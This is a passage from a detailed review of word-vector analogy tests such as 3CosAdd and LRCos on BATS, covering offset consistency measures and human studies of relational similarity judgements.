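They also checked where b ranked among the nearest neighbours of b*. With GloVe, 3CosAdd solved 53.3% of the questions in which b was among the ten or so nearest neighbours, and 6.5% of those in which b ranked below about 90th. The second group made up over 40% of all questions.

The distance between the vectors of paired words could explain why some types of relation are so much easier to solve than others. GloVe solved about 59% of the inflectional questions, 26% of the encyclopedic ones and 8% of the derivational ones. (Rogers and colleagues misprint these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08% in their main text, but the appendix has the correct percentages.) "Man" and "woman" occur with many of the same verbs, such as "sit", "sleep" and "drink". "Govern" and "government" play different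 parts in a sentence, so their vectors are likely to be further apart.

The trend is very steep, but it doesn't show that closeness is the only cause. Inflected forms may be close together and also have more regular offsets than other pairs, so both could contribute to the score. We would also expect some closeness if the theory were true, because if "Paris" and "France" differed only in that one is the capital of the other, they should be alike in everything else.

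Rogers and colleagues asked for "remarry" ten times, always starting from "marry" and changing only the example pair. The pair apply : reapply gave the right answer. Tell : retell gave "betrothed", acquire : reacquire gave "fiancée", and most of the others gave "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the differences must come from the offsets between the words in each example pair. Evidently the prefix "re-" doesn't correspond to one consistent offset, even though it changes the meaning of all these verbs in much the same way.

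LRCos, a method from 2016, uses no offset. It trains a classifier on the answers to the other pairs, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", then looks for a word in that class that is close to b. With GloVe vectors it solved 44.3% of BATS, compared with 26.1% for 3CosAdd, and allowing the question words as answers made almost no difference. Combining closeness to b with membership of the right class therefore solved far more questions than vector arithmetic, though the comparison is slightly unfair because LRCos learns from many pairs and 3CosAdd from one. LRCos also did much better on answers close to b, solving 1.8% of the questions in the lowest similarity band and 88.5% in the band from 0.8 to 0.9.

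### Counting the hints in bits

*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (Montalvão, 2022) measures closeness and the offset on the same scale, in bits, by treating each question as a guessing game. Without any hint, a player must choose among the 400,000 words in GloVe's vocabulary, an uncertainty of log₂ 400,000 = 18.6 bits. Each bit of information halves the number of equally likely words. The player then gets two hints, first that the answer is close to b, and then that it lies in the direction of a* − a.

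Montalvão estimated how many words remain after each hint from the right word's rank. A word in fifth place, for example, counts as one of nine equally likely candidates, because fifth is the middle of nine. On the Google set, closeness supplied 15.3 bits on average and the offset another 1.8. On BATS, the offset supplied 2.4 bits for encyclopedic relations, 1.9 for inflections and 0.9 for derivations. For the thesaurus-like relations it supplied −1.0 bits, so adding the offset doubled the number of words left to search.

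Ordinary accuracy makes the offset look more important than these figures do. For countries and nationalities, such as Albania and Albanian, closeness alone gave an estimated accuracy of 29.5%, equivalent to a random choice among 3.4 words. Adding the offset more than doubled accuracy, to 68.8%, but this is equivalent to a choice among about 1.5 words, so the offset eliminated only about two candidates.

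The comparison puts the offset at somewhat of a disadvantage, though, because it always counts closeness first. In the nationality questions, closeness supplied 16.8 of the 18.6 bits, so the offset could add at most 1.8, and it added 1.2. The offset sometimes added more when closeness supplied less. For superlatives such as bad : worst, the offset added 5.1 bits and raised the estimated accuracy from 1.3% to 46.6%. Counting the offset before closeness could also change the balance. Knowing only that the answer is a capital city would narrow 400,000 words to a few hundred, which would supply about ten bits.

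### Three parts of the score

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed algebraically how closeness enters the score. Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for the offset b* − b. Apart from division by the vectors' lengths, 3CosAdd gives the right answer a score of (b + o_a) · b*. Since b* is the same as b + o_b, this splits into three parts:

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

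The first part, b · b*, depends on within-pair similarity, which is how close b is to its own partner. The part o_a · o_b depends on how similar the two offsets are, which is what the test was meant to measure. The remaining part, o_a · b, doesn't involve b*, so it is the same for every candidate.

In the "scream" example the three parts are 0.9, −0.04 and 0. Their sum is 0.86, and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives the cosine of 0.83. The whole score comes from within-pair similarity, and the offsets slightly reduce it.

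Fournier and colleagues averaged each part for all 40 BATS relations, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Within-pair similarity was large compared with the other parts. Offset similarity was positive in every relation but almost always smaller, so a shared direction helps the right answer, but much less than closeness within the pair does.

The same algebra shows what it would take for b* to beat b without the ban. With vectors of length 1, b* gets the higher score only if

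o_a · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The right-hand side is half the squared length of o_b, so adding the offset must move b more than halfway towards b*. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. In Fournier and colleagues' word2vec vectors, the average cosine between offsets was about 0.3 for inflections and lower for the other types, so it is unsurprising that b usually scores higher than b*. A cosine of 0.3 may still reflect a real regularity, but testing that requires a comparison with mismatched pairs, which 3CosAdd doesn't make.

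### Are the offsets too short?

Researchers disagree about why the arithmetic so often returns b. Rogers and colleagues thought that adding the offset typically moves b too little to reach another word. Schluter inferred from the many wrong answers of b that the offset fails because the words in a pair are often so close that subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing.

Fournier and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that offsets have similar lengths, so if the offset from b to b* is long enough to connect those two words, the offset from a to a* should be long enough as well. They also measured the offsets and found them about as long as the word vectors.

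Two words can be near neighbours by the standards of the space and still have a long offset between them. For two vectors of length 1, the length of the offset is √(2 − 2cos). At a cosine of 0.5, the offset is exactly as long as either word vector. That cosine is high for words in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where many pairs have cosines near zero. Even at a cosine of 0.8, the offset is 0.63 times as long as a word vector.

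Rogers and colleagues' own figures support Fournier and colleagues. With GloVe vectors scaled to length 1, the cosine between a and a* was below 0.5 in about 62% of the BATS questions, which makes those offsets longer than the word vectors themselves. It was 0.8 or more in only about 3%. Offsets between singular and plural nouns are shorter than most, but hardly any offset in the set is close to zero.

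A long offset can still leave b as the nearest word. Suppose the offset is as long as b and perpendicular to it. The sum then lies 45 degrees away from b, with a cosine of 0.71, and few other words are likely to be that close to the sum. Fournier and colleagues conclude that adding the offset to b gives a point far from every word in the vocabulary, with b still the nearest. The nearest word is usually b, and this seems to be because the offsets point in different directions, with their length making little difference.

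### Normalised vectors and flat plots

Schluter also objected to scaling all vectors to length 1 before the test. The original 300-number GloVe vectors have an average length of about 5, with considerable variation. When Schluter kept these lengths, accuracy on the Google set fell from 71.85% to 65.32%. With 50 numbers per word, it fell from 46.24% to 20.58%. Schluter takes this to mean that the scaling distorts the space and that a good part of the reported success comes from putting all the words on a sphere.

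This objection is weaker than the one about question words. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a candidate's vector, but a longer question-word vector still counts for more in the sum of the three. Scaling the three vectors to the same length gives them equal weight, which is reasonable if meaning lies in a vector's direction. But it narrows the claim, because the regularity then holds for the scaled vectors and less well for the ones the program learned. The effect is also fairly small at 300 numbers per word, and when the question words were allowed as answers, the unscaled vectors did better, at 25.94% compared with 19.42%.

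Schluter's warning about pictures is more persuasive. Articles on word vectors often include a flat plot in which the lines joining related words, such as countries and their capitals, run almost parallel. These plots usually come from principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions along which the points vary most and discards the rest. If the analysis covers the entire vocabulary, those two directions may have nothing to do with capitals. The offset from a country to its capital may be almost perpendicular to the plane of the plot, in which case offsets that are parallel in the full space would not appear as parallel lines.

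Applying it only to the countries and capitals creates the opposite problem. If the two groups form separate clusters, the gap between the clusters is the biggest difference among the points, so the plot will show one group on each side. The lines joining countries to capitals then look roughly parallel even if the pairs are shuffled.

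## Whether related word pairs share a direction

Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.3 between inflectional offsets, but this figure means little without the same measurement for wrongly paired words, whose offsets can also be parallel. Suppose France lies at (0, 0), Paris at (10, 1), China at (0, 1) and Beijing at (10, 0). The offset from France to Paris is (10, 1) and from China to Beijing (10, −1), so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. If each country is paired with the other's capital, both offsets become (10, 0) and the cosine rises to 1. This space separates countries from capitals, but it doesn't encode which capital belongs to which country. Adding the offset from China to Beijing to France gives (10, −1), which is nearer to Beijing than to Paris.

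### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues proposed one score for how parallel the offsets in a relation are and another for whether the correct pairing makes them so. Offset concentration is the first of these. For a relation with N word pairs, divide each offset by its own length to get o₁ to o_N, and then take

offset concentration = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} oᵢ · oⱼ

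Offset concentration is the average cosine between the offsets of two different word pairs. A BATS relation with 50 word pairs has 1,225 such cosines. Some researchers instead report the average cosine between the offsets and their mean direction, which is higher unless all the offsets point the same way. It equals √(1/N + (N − 1)/N × offset concentration), where N is the number of word pairs. With 50 pairs, an offset concentration of 0 gives 0.14, and 0.3 gives 0.56.

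Pairing consistency compares the true offsets with shuffled ones. Fournier and colleagues kept the start words of a relation in place and dealt out its end words in a new random order, avoiding the true pairs. They then computed all the cosines among the shuffled offsets, as they had for the true ones, and measured how well the two collections separate. Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. If the true cosines were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the shuffled ones 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the true cosine would win six of the nine possible comparisons, and the AUC would be 0.67. With 50 shuffles per relation, the score is

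pairing consistency = 1/50 × Σₛ AUC(sim(O), sim(Oₛ))

where sim(O) is the collection of cosines among the true offsets and sim(Oₛ) the collection for shuffle number s. A score of 1 means that every true cosine beats every shuffled one, and 0.5 means that correct pairing makes no difference. The four-word example scores 0, because its only true cosine is lower than its only shuffled one.

### What remains in word2vec

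These are the scores for the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, averaged over the ten BATS relations of each type:

| Relations | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Concentration, mismatched categories | Pairing consistency, true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | .295 | .111 | .147 | .851 |
| Derivational | .156 | .088 | .120 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic | .198 | .170 | .260 | .559 |
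| Lexicographic | .031 | .015 | .093 | .539 |

Fournier and colleagues built mismatched categories by taking the start words from one relation and the end words from another of the same type. These pairs share no relation, but in the encyclopedic group their offsets were more parallel than those of the real pairs, with a concentration of .260 against .198. The researchers suggest that mismatched groups of words may lie further apart, which would narrow the angles between the offsets. Replacing the encyclopedic start words with random words still gave a concentration of .204. The concentration fell to zero only when both ends were random, so a coherent group of words at one end is enough to make offsets point broadly the same way. All of these artificial sets had a pairing consistency within .001 of 0.5.

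Inflection pairs do share a direction. The cosine for true pairs is higher than for shuffled pairs 85% of the time, and shuffling removes well over half of the concentration. The effect is weaker for derivations. For encyclopedic relations, such as countries and capitals, shuffling removes only about a seventh of the concentration, and pairing consistency is not far above chance, so most of the parallelism evidently comes from the clusters.

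Even an inflectional concentration of .295 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) therefore call the parallelism weak and note that the offsets tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than those of unmatched pairs. Pairing consistency can still be high because it measures how often the true cosines are higher, not how much higher they are.

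Some of the low scores may be due more to the relations than to the vectors. Synonyms have no natural order, and turning sofa : couch into couch : sofa reverses the offset. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues, 2015) leaves symmetric relations such as synonymy out of its study of offsets. It also cites a 2013 study by Makrai and colleagues, who divided antonyms into classes such as time, distance and gender. In about two thirds of the classes, the offsets were significantly more correlated than random ones, so a single list of antonyms may well mix several directions. Among the encyclopedic relations, colours are awkward because different things can share a colour. Exchanging the end words of blood : red and rose : red, for example, changes nothing.

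The ranking of relation types seems inconsistent with Montalvão's estimates, in which the offset helped more with encyclopedic relations than with inflections. Clusters could explain the difference. An offset from France to Beijing joins the wrong pair, but it still points towards capitals and so rules out most of the vocabulary. Montalvão holds that a shuffled offset should carry no information, and considers the scores of 0.5 for shuffled pairs consistent with this. That doesn't seem to follow, since a score of 0.5 means only that one set of wrong pairs is no more parallel than another.

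A later test gave similar results with different training text. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, trained vectors on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia and measured pairing consistency on BATS. Skip-gram scored .675 and GloVe .667, while the four word2vec scores in the table above average .657. A simpler model of their own, which pulls together the vectors of words that occur together and pushes other words away, scored .677. At that score, shuffled pairs are still more parallel than the real ones in about a third of comparisons, so the paper goes too far in taking it to show that the model doesn't wrongly produce parallel offsets for words that form no analogy.

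### Where the usual test ranks embeddings differently

If 3CosAdd accuracy were a good stand-in for shared directions, the two measures would at least put embeddings in the same order. Fournier and colleagues found that they don't. Each cell below gives 3CosAdd accuracy, with the question words forbidden, followed by pairing consistency:

| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic |
|---|---|---|---|
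| word2vec | 68.6%, .851 | 15.8%, .679 | 19.8%, .559 |
| GloVe | 64.5%, .860 | 16.7%, .710 | 28.1%, .623 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0%, .924 | 6.0%, .805 | 5.6%, .674 |
| GPT-2 | 11.9%, .651 | 35.9%, .732 | 1.4%, .513 |

Numberbatch is an embedding that also draws on ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge. The GPT-2 row uses the fixed vectors that this 2019 language model starts with before it takes context into account.

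Numberbatch has the highest pairing consistency in every column, but it solves about half as many inflectional questions as word2vec and is the least accurate of the four embeddings on derivations. The ban on answering with a word from the question explains part of this mismatch. When Fournier and colleagues lifted it, Numberbatch solved 22.6% of the inflectional questions, GloVe 22.4% and word2vec 9.9%. Numberbatch also draws on a knowledge graph, so its lead in consistency doesn't show what a program can learn from text alone. The differences are smaller between GloVe and word2vec, which both learn only from text. Word2vec is more accurate on inflections, and GloVe is slightly more consistent.

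The two measures also rank relation types differently. Word2vec and GloVe both solve more encyclopedic questions than derivational ones, but both have higher pairing consistency on derivational relations. Fournier and colleagues think the clusters probably inflate the encyclopedic accuracy, because they can help 3CosAdd find a capital city even without a consistent offset from countries to their own capitals.

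### One verb and ten example pairs

Derivations lie between the clear regularity of inflections and the near absence of one among synonyms. The scores from the ten attempts by Rogers and colleagues to get from "marry" to "remarry" show how such a half-regular relation behaves. They are cosines with the sum that 3CosAdd computes:

| Example pair | Answer | Score of the answer | Score of "remarry" |
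|---|---|---|---|
| acquire : reacquire | fiancée | 0.54 | below 0.51 |
| tell : retell | betrothed | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| engage : reengage | eloped | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| appear : reappear | marries | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| establish : reestablish | marries | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| invest : reinvest | marries | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| adjust : readjust | marrying | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| arrange : rearrange | marrying | 0.52 | 0.43 |
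| discover : rediscover | marrying | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| apply : reapply | remarry | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The known scores of "remarry" range from 0.43 to 0.57, another sign that the offsets differ. But one success in ten makes the relation look less regular than it is, because "remarry" very narrowly missed first place in several of the failures. It scored higher with invest : reinvest, where "marries" outscored it, than with apply : reapply, where it ranked first because the other candidates scored lower. Counting right answers is therefore a crude way to measure how regular an offset is, even within a single relation.

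The prefix "re-" means much the same in every pair, but the offsets differ, partly because an offset can also include a change of subject. In examples from Vylomova and colleagues, "union" occurs mostly in texts about trade unions and "reunion" in texts about social get-togethers, while "entry" has to do with competitions and schools and "reentry" with space travel. Rogers and colleagues add that one might expect "re-" to affect the surrounding words, for instance by making "again" more frequent, but that there is no reason for the effect to be exactly the same size for every verb.

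### Finding the answer by its class

Mikolov and colleagues had already raised accuracy by averaging the offsets of several example pairs. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka tested this approach on BATS in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (2016). They set aside two of a relation's 50 pairs as questions, learned from the other 48, and repeated this with different pairs set aside. Their method, 3CosAvg, adds the average offset of the example pairs to the question word b and returns the nearest word.

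The average offset from countries to their capitals equals the average capital vector minus the average country vector. It would be the same if the capitals were matched with different countries, so it can't depend on which capital belongs to which country. Whether adding it to France leads to Paris depends on whether Paris lies in the same position relative to the centre of the capitals as France does relative to the centre of the countries.

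Their other method is LRCos, which, as described earlier, uses a classifier instead of an offset. The classifier is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a word's coordinates into a probability. The end words of the example pairs, such as capitals, serve as positive examples. The start words and an equal number of random words serve as negative ones. For a new word b, LRCos returns the word x with the highest value of

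P(x belongs to the class of end words) × cos(x, b)

The percentages of BATS questions that the three methods solved with skip-gram vectors are as follows:

| Relations | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| Derivational | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Lexicographic | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

On derivations, LRCos solved four times as many questions as 3CosAdd. With vectors made from compressed word counts, LRCos solved 30.4% and 3CosAdd solved 9.8%. Drozd and colleagues conclude that a low 3CosAdd score doesn't prove that an embedding lacks a relation, because another method may recover it from the same vectors.

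That conclusion is right, but LRCos's accuracy is not evidence that related pairs share a common offset. LRCos identifies the class of the answer with a weighted sum of coordinates, which defines a direction, so its success suggests that a class such as "words ending in -ness" corresponds at least roughly to a direction in the space. It chooses a word within the class only by closeness to b, so it doesn't need the offset from each word to its partner to be the same. The embeddings hold information about the relation in two parts, the class of the answer and its closeness to b, and a single offset captures their combination badly.

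Drozd and colleagues sorted by hand the wrong answers that the compressed counts produced for a few relations. For verbs with "re-", correct answers rose from 26% with 3CosAdd to 48% with LRCos. Other forms of a word in the question, such as "growing" where the answer should have been "regrow", made up 23% of 3CosAdd's answers and none of LRCos's. But partly correct answers, which have the right feature in the wrong word, doubled from 14% to 28%. In another relation, one such mistake was "realizes" as the third-person form of "happen", where the classifier identified the right class but closeness selected the wrong word from it.

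LRCos also gained less where the answers form no natural class. Words that share a prefix or suffix form a fairly coherent group, whereas the synonyms in BATS include nouns, verbs and adjectives. On encyclopedic relations with GloVe vectors, the plain average offset did better than LRCos, at 44.8% against 40.6%.

The gap between the methods widened as Drozd and colleagues increased the compressed vectors from 100 to 1,200 numbers per word. 3CosAdd often stopped improving or got slightly worse, while LRCos continued to gain. They attribute this to most of the added coordinates being irrelevant to the relation in question. A regression can give those coordinates weights near zero, whereas an offset includes all of them equally. They acknowledge that a method that learns from examples might be too good at ignoring noise to serve as a fair benchmark for embeddings.

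LRCos does better than 3CosAdd with some newer embeddings and worse with others. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on BATS with 13 kinds of vector, seven of them from large language models, entering each word into the models by itself. Compared with 3CosAdd, LRCos raised accuracy from 32% to 46% for word2vec, from 35% to 49% for GloVe and from 40% to 53% for an embedding model based on Google's PaLM 2. It lowered accuracy from 41% to 37.5% for OpenAI's ada-002, and slightly for LLaMA2 and OpenELM.

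Mahajan and colleagues found high cosines even between randomly chosen words in these three models, among others, and that may be the reason. LRCos multiplies by the cosine with b, and if nearly all cosines are high, that factor barely distinguishes the candidates. 3CosAdd adds and subtracts cosines, so raising all of them by the same amount leaves its ranking unchanged. Because Mahajan and colleagues excluded the question words as answers and made no comparison with shuffled pairs, their 3CosAdd figures, including the relatively high ones for ada-002, can't show whether the offsets in these newer models are consistent.

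### Sorting offsets into relations

Vylomova and colleagues examined whether the relation between two words can be identified from their offset alone. They started from complete pairs, unlike the tests so far, which start from one word and look for another. They collected 12,458 word pairs in 15 relations, including whole and part (airplane : cockpit) and collective noun and members (army : ants).

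Researchers first grouped the offsets with a clustering program that was not given the relations. With word2vec vectors, about 90% of the pairs like "accept" and "accepts" ended up in one cluster. The researchers then measured the scatter of each relation on a scale where 0 means that all its pairs share a cluster. Plurals and the three verb relations scored between 0.05 and 0.09, while relations of meaning, such as parts and causes, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. This order agrees with the one from pairing consistency. Some clusters, though, formed around a word rather than a relation. The collective nouns shared a large mixed cluster with other pairs whose second word was an animal.

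Relations of meaning became much easier to recognise with training. Vylomova and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify which of nine relations each offset came from. Its average F-score was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. The F-score combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepts. Even part–whole pairs, which had been widely scattered in the clustering, reached 0.97.

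The task was made easier because every pair belonged to one of the nine relations. When Vylomova and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each relation and added random pairs to the test, precision fell to 0.13 for part–whole pairs and 0.43 for collective nouns. The classifiers accepted turn : took as a past tense and have : works as a third-person form. They had learned which kinds of word occur in each position, much as an embedding space can separate countries from capitals without matching each country to its capital.

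Vylomova and colleagues then added two kinds of wrong pair to the training data. Some were true pairs in reverse order, and others combined a start word with a random end word from the same relation, a method Fournier and colleagues later used for their baseline. Precision on part–whole pairs rose from 0.13 to 0.95, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.84. For collective nouns, precision rose to 0.97, but recall fell from 0.74 to 0.41. For pairs with "re-", the classifier made no false identifications, but it found only 29% of the true pairs before the change and 13% after.

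A classifier can also succeed by memorising words. If it has seen the pairs (animal, cat) and (animal, dog), it may accept any pair that begins with "animal". To prevent this, Vylomova and colleagues repeated the test with training and test pairs that shared no words. As they added more random pairs, up to five times the number of true ones, the original classifiers quickly lost precision. The classifiers trained with wrong pairs lost little precision, but they missed many more of the true pairs.

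This is better evidence than a high score on nine known relations, but it doesn't show that related pairs share a direction. The separate classifiers could draw curved boundaries, so they may have accepted offsets that point in several directions. The test also mixed true pairs with random ones but didn't include shuffled pairs. A classifier could reject nearly all the random pairs and still accept a shuffled pair such as cart and cockpit.

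## How people judge relations between words

The idea that a relation is an offset began as a theory about people, forty years before word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that concepts are arranged in memory like points in a space. Someone completing a : a* :: b : ? would find the point b + a* − a and pick the available answer closest to it. This is called the parallelogram model because the four points form a parallelogram. If people don't judge relations this way, a low score on the analogy test is less of a fault in an embedding, because the test measures a regularity that speakers' judgements lack.

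### Analogies between animals

Rumelhart and Abrahamson took their space from Nancy Henley. In 1969 she had asked people to rate the difference between every pair of 30 common mammals from 0 to 10. A program then positioned the animals so that the distances between them reflected the ratings. Three dimensions were enough, and they roughly correspond to size, ferocity and humanness.

The questions combined animals at random, as in rat : pig :: goat : ?, and offered four answers at different distances from the ideal point. The options here were chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep, and the best answer was "cow". Thirty-five students answered 30 questions each. About 71% of their first choices went to the option nearest the ideal point and fewer than 5% to the farthest, whereas guessing would give each option 25%. To predict each option's share of first choices, Rumelhart and Abrahamson assumed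 that the probability of choosing an option at distance d is proportional to e^(−αd). With α = 2.9 for every question, the predicted and actual numbers of students choosing each option correlated at 0.93.

Their second experiment was a harder test. In the model only the ideal point matters, and the words that lead to it make no difference. Gorilla : deer :: bear : ? and beaver : sheep :: dog : ? have almost the same ideal point, so people should spread their choices over the same four options in the same way. With 44 participants and 12 such pairs of questions, the differences added up to a chi-squared value of 109.7, where chance alone would give about 60. Two of the 23 comparisons caused much of the excess. Without them the total is 70.5, where chance would give about 54, and that isn't clearly too high. (The paper prints 84.0, apparently because it subtracted only the larger of the two.)

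Rumelhart and Abrahamson also used analogies to teach 25 people about three invented animals, including the "bof". Learners guessed the answer to questions such as sheep : cat :: bof : ? and then saw the correct answer, here "bear". Afterwards they rated how different a bof was from each real mammal. These ratings correlated at 0.95 with the mammals' distances from the bof's intended position, between the elephant and the camel.

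These are good results for such a simple rule, but the material suited it. There is no name for the relation between a rat and a pig, so participants had little to compare except general qualities such as size, which are the dimensions of Henley's space. People may also have used a simpler rule, which the 71% result does not rule out. In 1993 Sadler and Shoben tested one with the names of occupations. Under their nearest-neighbour rule, a person checks whether a is closer to a* or to b. If a* is closer, the person looks for a word close to b. If b is closer, the person looks for a word close to a*. This rule fitted people's choices better than the parallelogram did.

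### Completing analogies without options

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, compared such rules using word embeddings and a much wider range of relations. They recruited 61, 117 and 308 people online for three sets of open-ended questions and collected about 30 answers to each question. Some questions kept to one subject, such as answer : riddle :: solution : ?, and others crossed between subjects, such as answer : riddle :: key : ?. Peterson and colleagues built the largest set, of 600 questions, from SemEval's word pairs.

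People agreed with one another only moderately. On average, the most common answer to a question made up 55%, 53% and 47% of the responses in the three sets. For individual questions, this share ranged from 6% to 100%.

Peterson and colleagues then ranked the whole vocabulary, over two million words for GloVe and three million for word2vec, by closeness to b + a* − a (the parallelogram rule) and by closeness to b alone. In each ranking, they found the position of every answer that more than one person had given. Among the answers that the two rules ranked differently, closeness to b gave the better rank to 53.9% with word2vec and 56.8% with GloVe. The nearest-neighbour rule did no better than the parallelogram with word2vec and fell between the other two with GloVe. For the most common answer to each question, the parallelogram's median rank was slightly better than that of closeness to b,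 but the difference could be due to chance.

The margins are small, and counting wins doesn't show how far apart the ranks were. Still, the parallelogram uses two more words than its rival and should have won easily if people answered by adding an offset. The questions were mostly about semantic relations, for which Finley and colleagues had also found little gain from the offset. Peterson and colleagues warn that rushed or confused participants may have given a word similar to b, since similarity is easier to judge than a relation.

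### Rating how alike two relations are

To avoid this problem, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, showed people two complete word pairs and asked them to rate how similar the relationships were, from 1 to 7. They recruited 823 people and excluded 158 who failed attention checks. They took 30 word pairs for each of ten relations and compared every pair with every other pair from the same relation, for a total of 4,350 comparisons. Another 1,850 comparisons were between pairs from different relations. The average rating was 5.01 within a relation and 2.70 between relations of quite different types.

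If a relation is an offset, pairs with more parallel offsets should get higher ratings. This prediction worked best for people and their instruments, as in farmer : tractor. It failed completely for synonyms, opposites, and pairs such as fire : cold, in which the second word names a quality that the first lacks. Chen and colleagues also compared offsets by the distance between them, which depends on their length as well as their direction. This measure improved the results for opposites and pairs like fire : cold, and did very well for places and their contents, such as library : book.

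No single measure worked for all ten relations. For synonyms the reason seems clear, since two words are synonyms when the offset between them is short, and its direction hardly matters. In the later paper, Peterson and colleagues tested whether the differences between relations arose because people agreed less about some of them, and found that they didn't. They suggest that other embeddings might do better, or that people judge different relations in different ways.

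### Reversed comparisons and broken triangles

Better vectors might raise a low correlation, but some constraints apply to distances in any space. Distances are symmetric, so the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. They also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from x to z can't exceed the sum of the distances from x to y and from y to z. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) questioned whether human judgements of similarity meet either constraint. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike.

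Tversky replaced distance with a comparison of features. If A and B are the sets of features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers what the two share, and the others cover what only a or only b has. Suppose the shared features count for 4, North Korea's own for 2 and China's own for 6, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5.

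Chen and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in relations. They recruited 1,102 people, excluded 99, and collected about 50 ratings per order for each of 500 comparisons. Participants saw one word pair, thought about its relationship, and then saw the other. The average rating was 4.76 when angry : smile came before exhausted : run, and 2.36 in the opposite order. The researchers suggest that someone who starts with "angry" may think that angry people don't want to smile and exhausted people don't want to run. Someone who starts with "exhausted" may think that running exhausts people, whereas smiling doesn't make them angry.

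The order of the word pairs made a significant difference in 77 of the 500 comparisons (75 in the later paper), where chance would produce about 25. Order therefore affects some comparisons but not all, although with 50 ratings per order the experiment would miss many small differences. Asking people to settle on one pair's relationship first may also have made order matter more than usual. The cosine between two fixed offsets is the same in both orders, so it can't reproduce these effects.

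To test the triangle inequality, Chen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of three word pairs, such as nurse : patient, mother : baby and frog : tadpole. The middle pair involves care, like the first, and parenthood, like the last. Sixty people rated how good an analogy each two pairs in a set made. Analogies between the middle pair and the first or last averaged 5.44 and 5.43, while those between the first and last pairs averaged 2.99. The offsets in word2vec and GloVe showed no significant difference between the three kinds of analogy.

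To test the triangle inequality, Peterson and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and defined distance as −ln of the rescaled rating. In the nurse example, the average ratings of 5.55, 6.35 and 2.45 become 0.76, 0.89 and 0.24, and the distances are 0.28, 0.11 and 1.42. The longest distance is far greater than the sum of the other two. Nine of the 12 sets violated the inequality significantly.

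This evidence is weaker than the evidence on order. The researchers chose the 12 sets because they expected violations, so finding them in nine sets doesn't show how common violations are. The result also depends on how one converts ratings into distances. As Tversky pointed out, ratings can't easily refute the triangle inequality, because it concerns sums of distances. Adding 1.1 to all three distances in the nurse example would satisfy the inequality without changing their order.

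Chen and colleagues wrote that better embedding methods can't overcome these violations. This seems too strong for the triangles. Suppose the offset is (1, 0) for nurse : patient, (1, 1) for mother : baby and (0, 1) for frog : tadpole. The cosine is then 0.71 for each analogy that includes mother : baby, and 0 for the analogy between nurse : patient and frog : tadpole. This is much like the human pattern, so word2vec and GloVe could have produced it, but they didn't. The later paper is more cautious and allows that a model might still use one vector per word if it inferred the relation from context.

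### Graded relations and several good answers

Rogers and colleagues drew on this kind of psychology to argue that the analogy test rests on doubtful premises, including that two words either have a relation or don't. Relations are a matter of degree, even in grammar, where people perceive "settlement" as having a more distinct suffix than "government". This is a problem for the test, which marks every answer right or wrong, but not for embeddings, since cosines also vary by degree.

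The test also assumes that each question has one best answer. Rogers and colleagues ask what should complete "trout is to river as lion is to ...". "Den" fits if the river is the trout's home, and "savanna" fits if it is the trout's habitat. "Zoo" or even "circus" would also be valid to some degree. BATS accepts several answers, but no list could include them all. The objection to a single right answer applies to some relations much more than others. In the completions that Peterson and colleagues collected, agreement ranged from unanimous on some questions to almost none on others.

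Rogers and colleagues also object that reordering a sum can leave an offset with no apparent meaning. (Remarry − marry) + write makes some sense, because it suggests "rewrite". (Write − marry) + remarry is the same sum, but the difference between writing and marrying doesn't seem to mean anything. They conclude that one shouldn't treat offsets as components of meaning, and they wonder whether the offset between "man" and "woman" is femaleness, maleness or a change of gender. This is a fair objection to treating offsets that way, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic goes wrong. The reordered sum corresponds to marry : write :: remarry : ?, and "rewrite" is still a reasonable answer even though the relation between the first two words has no name.

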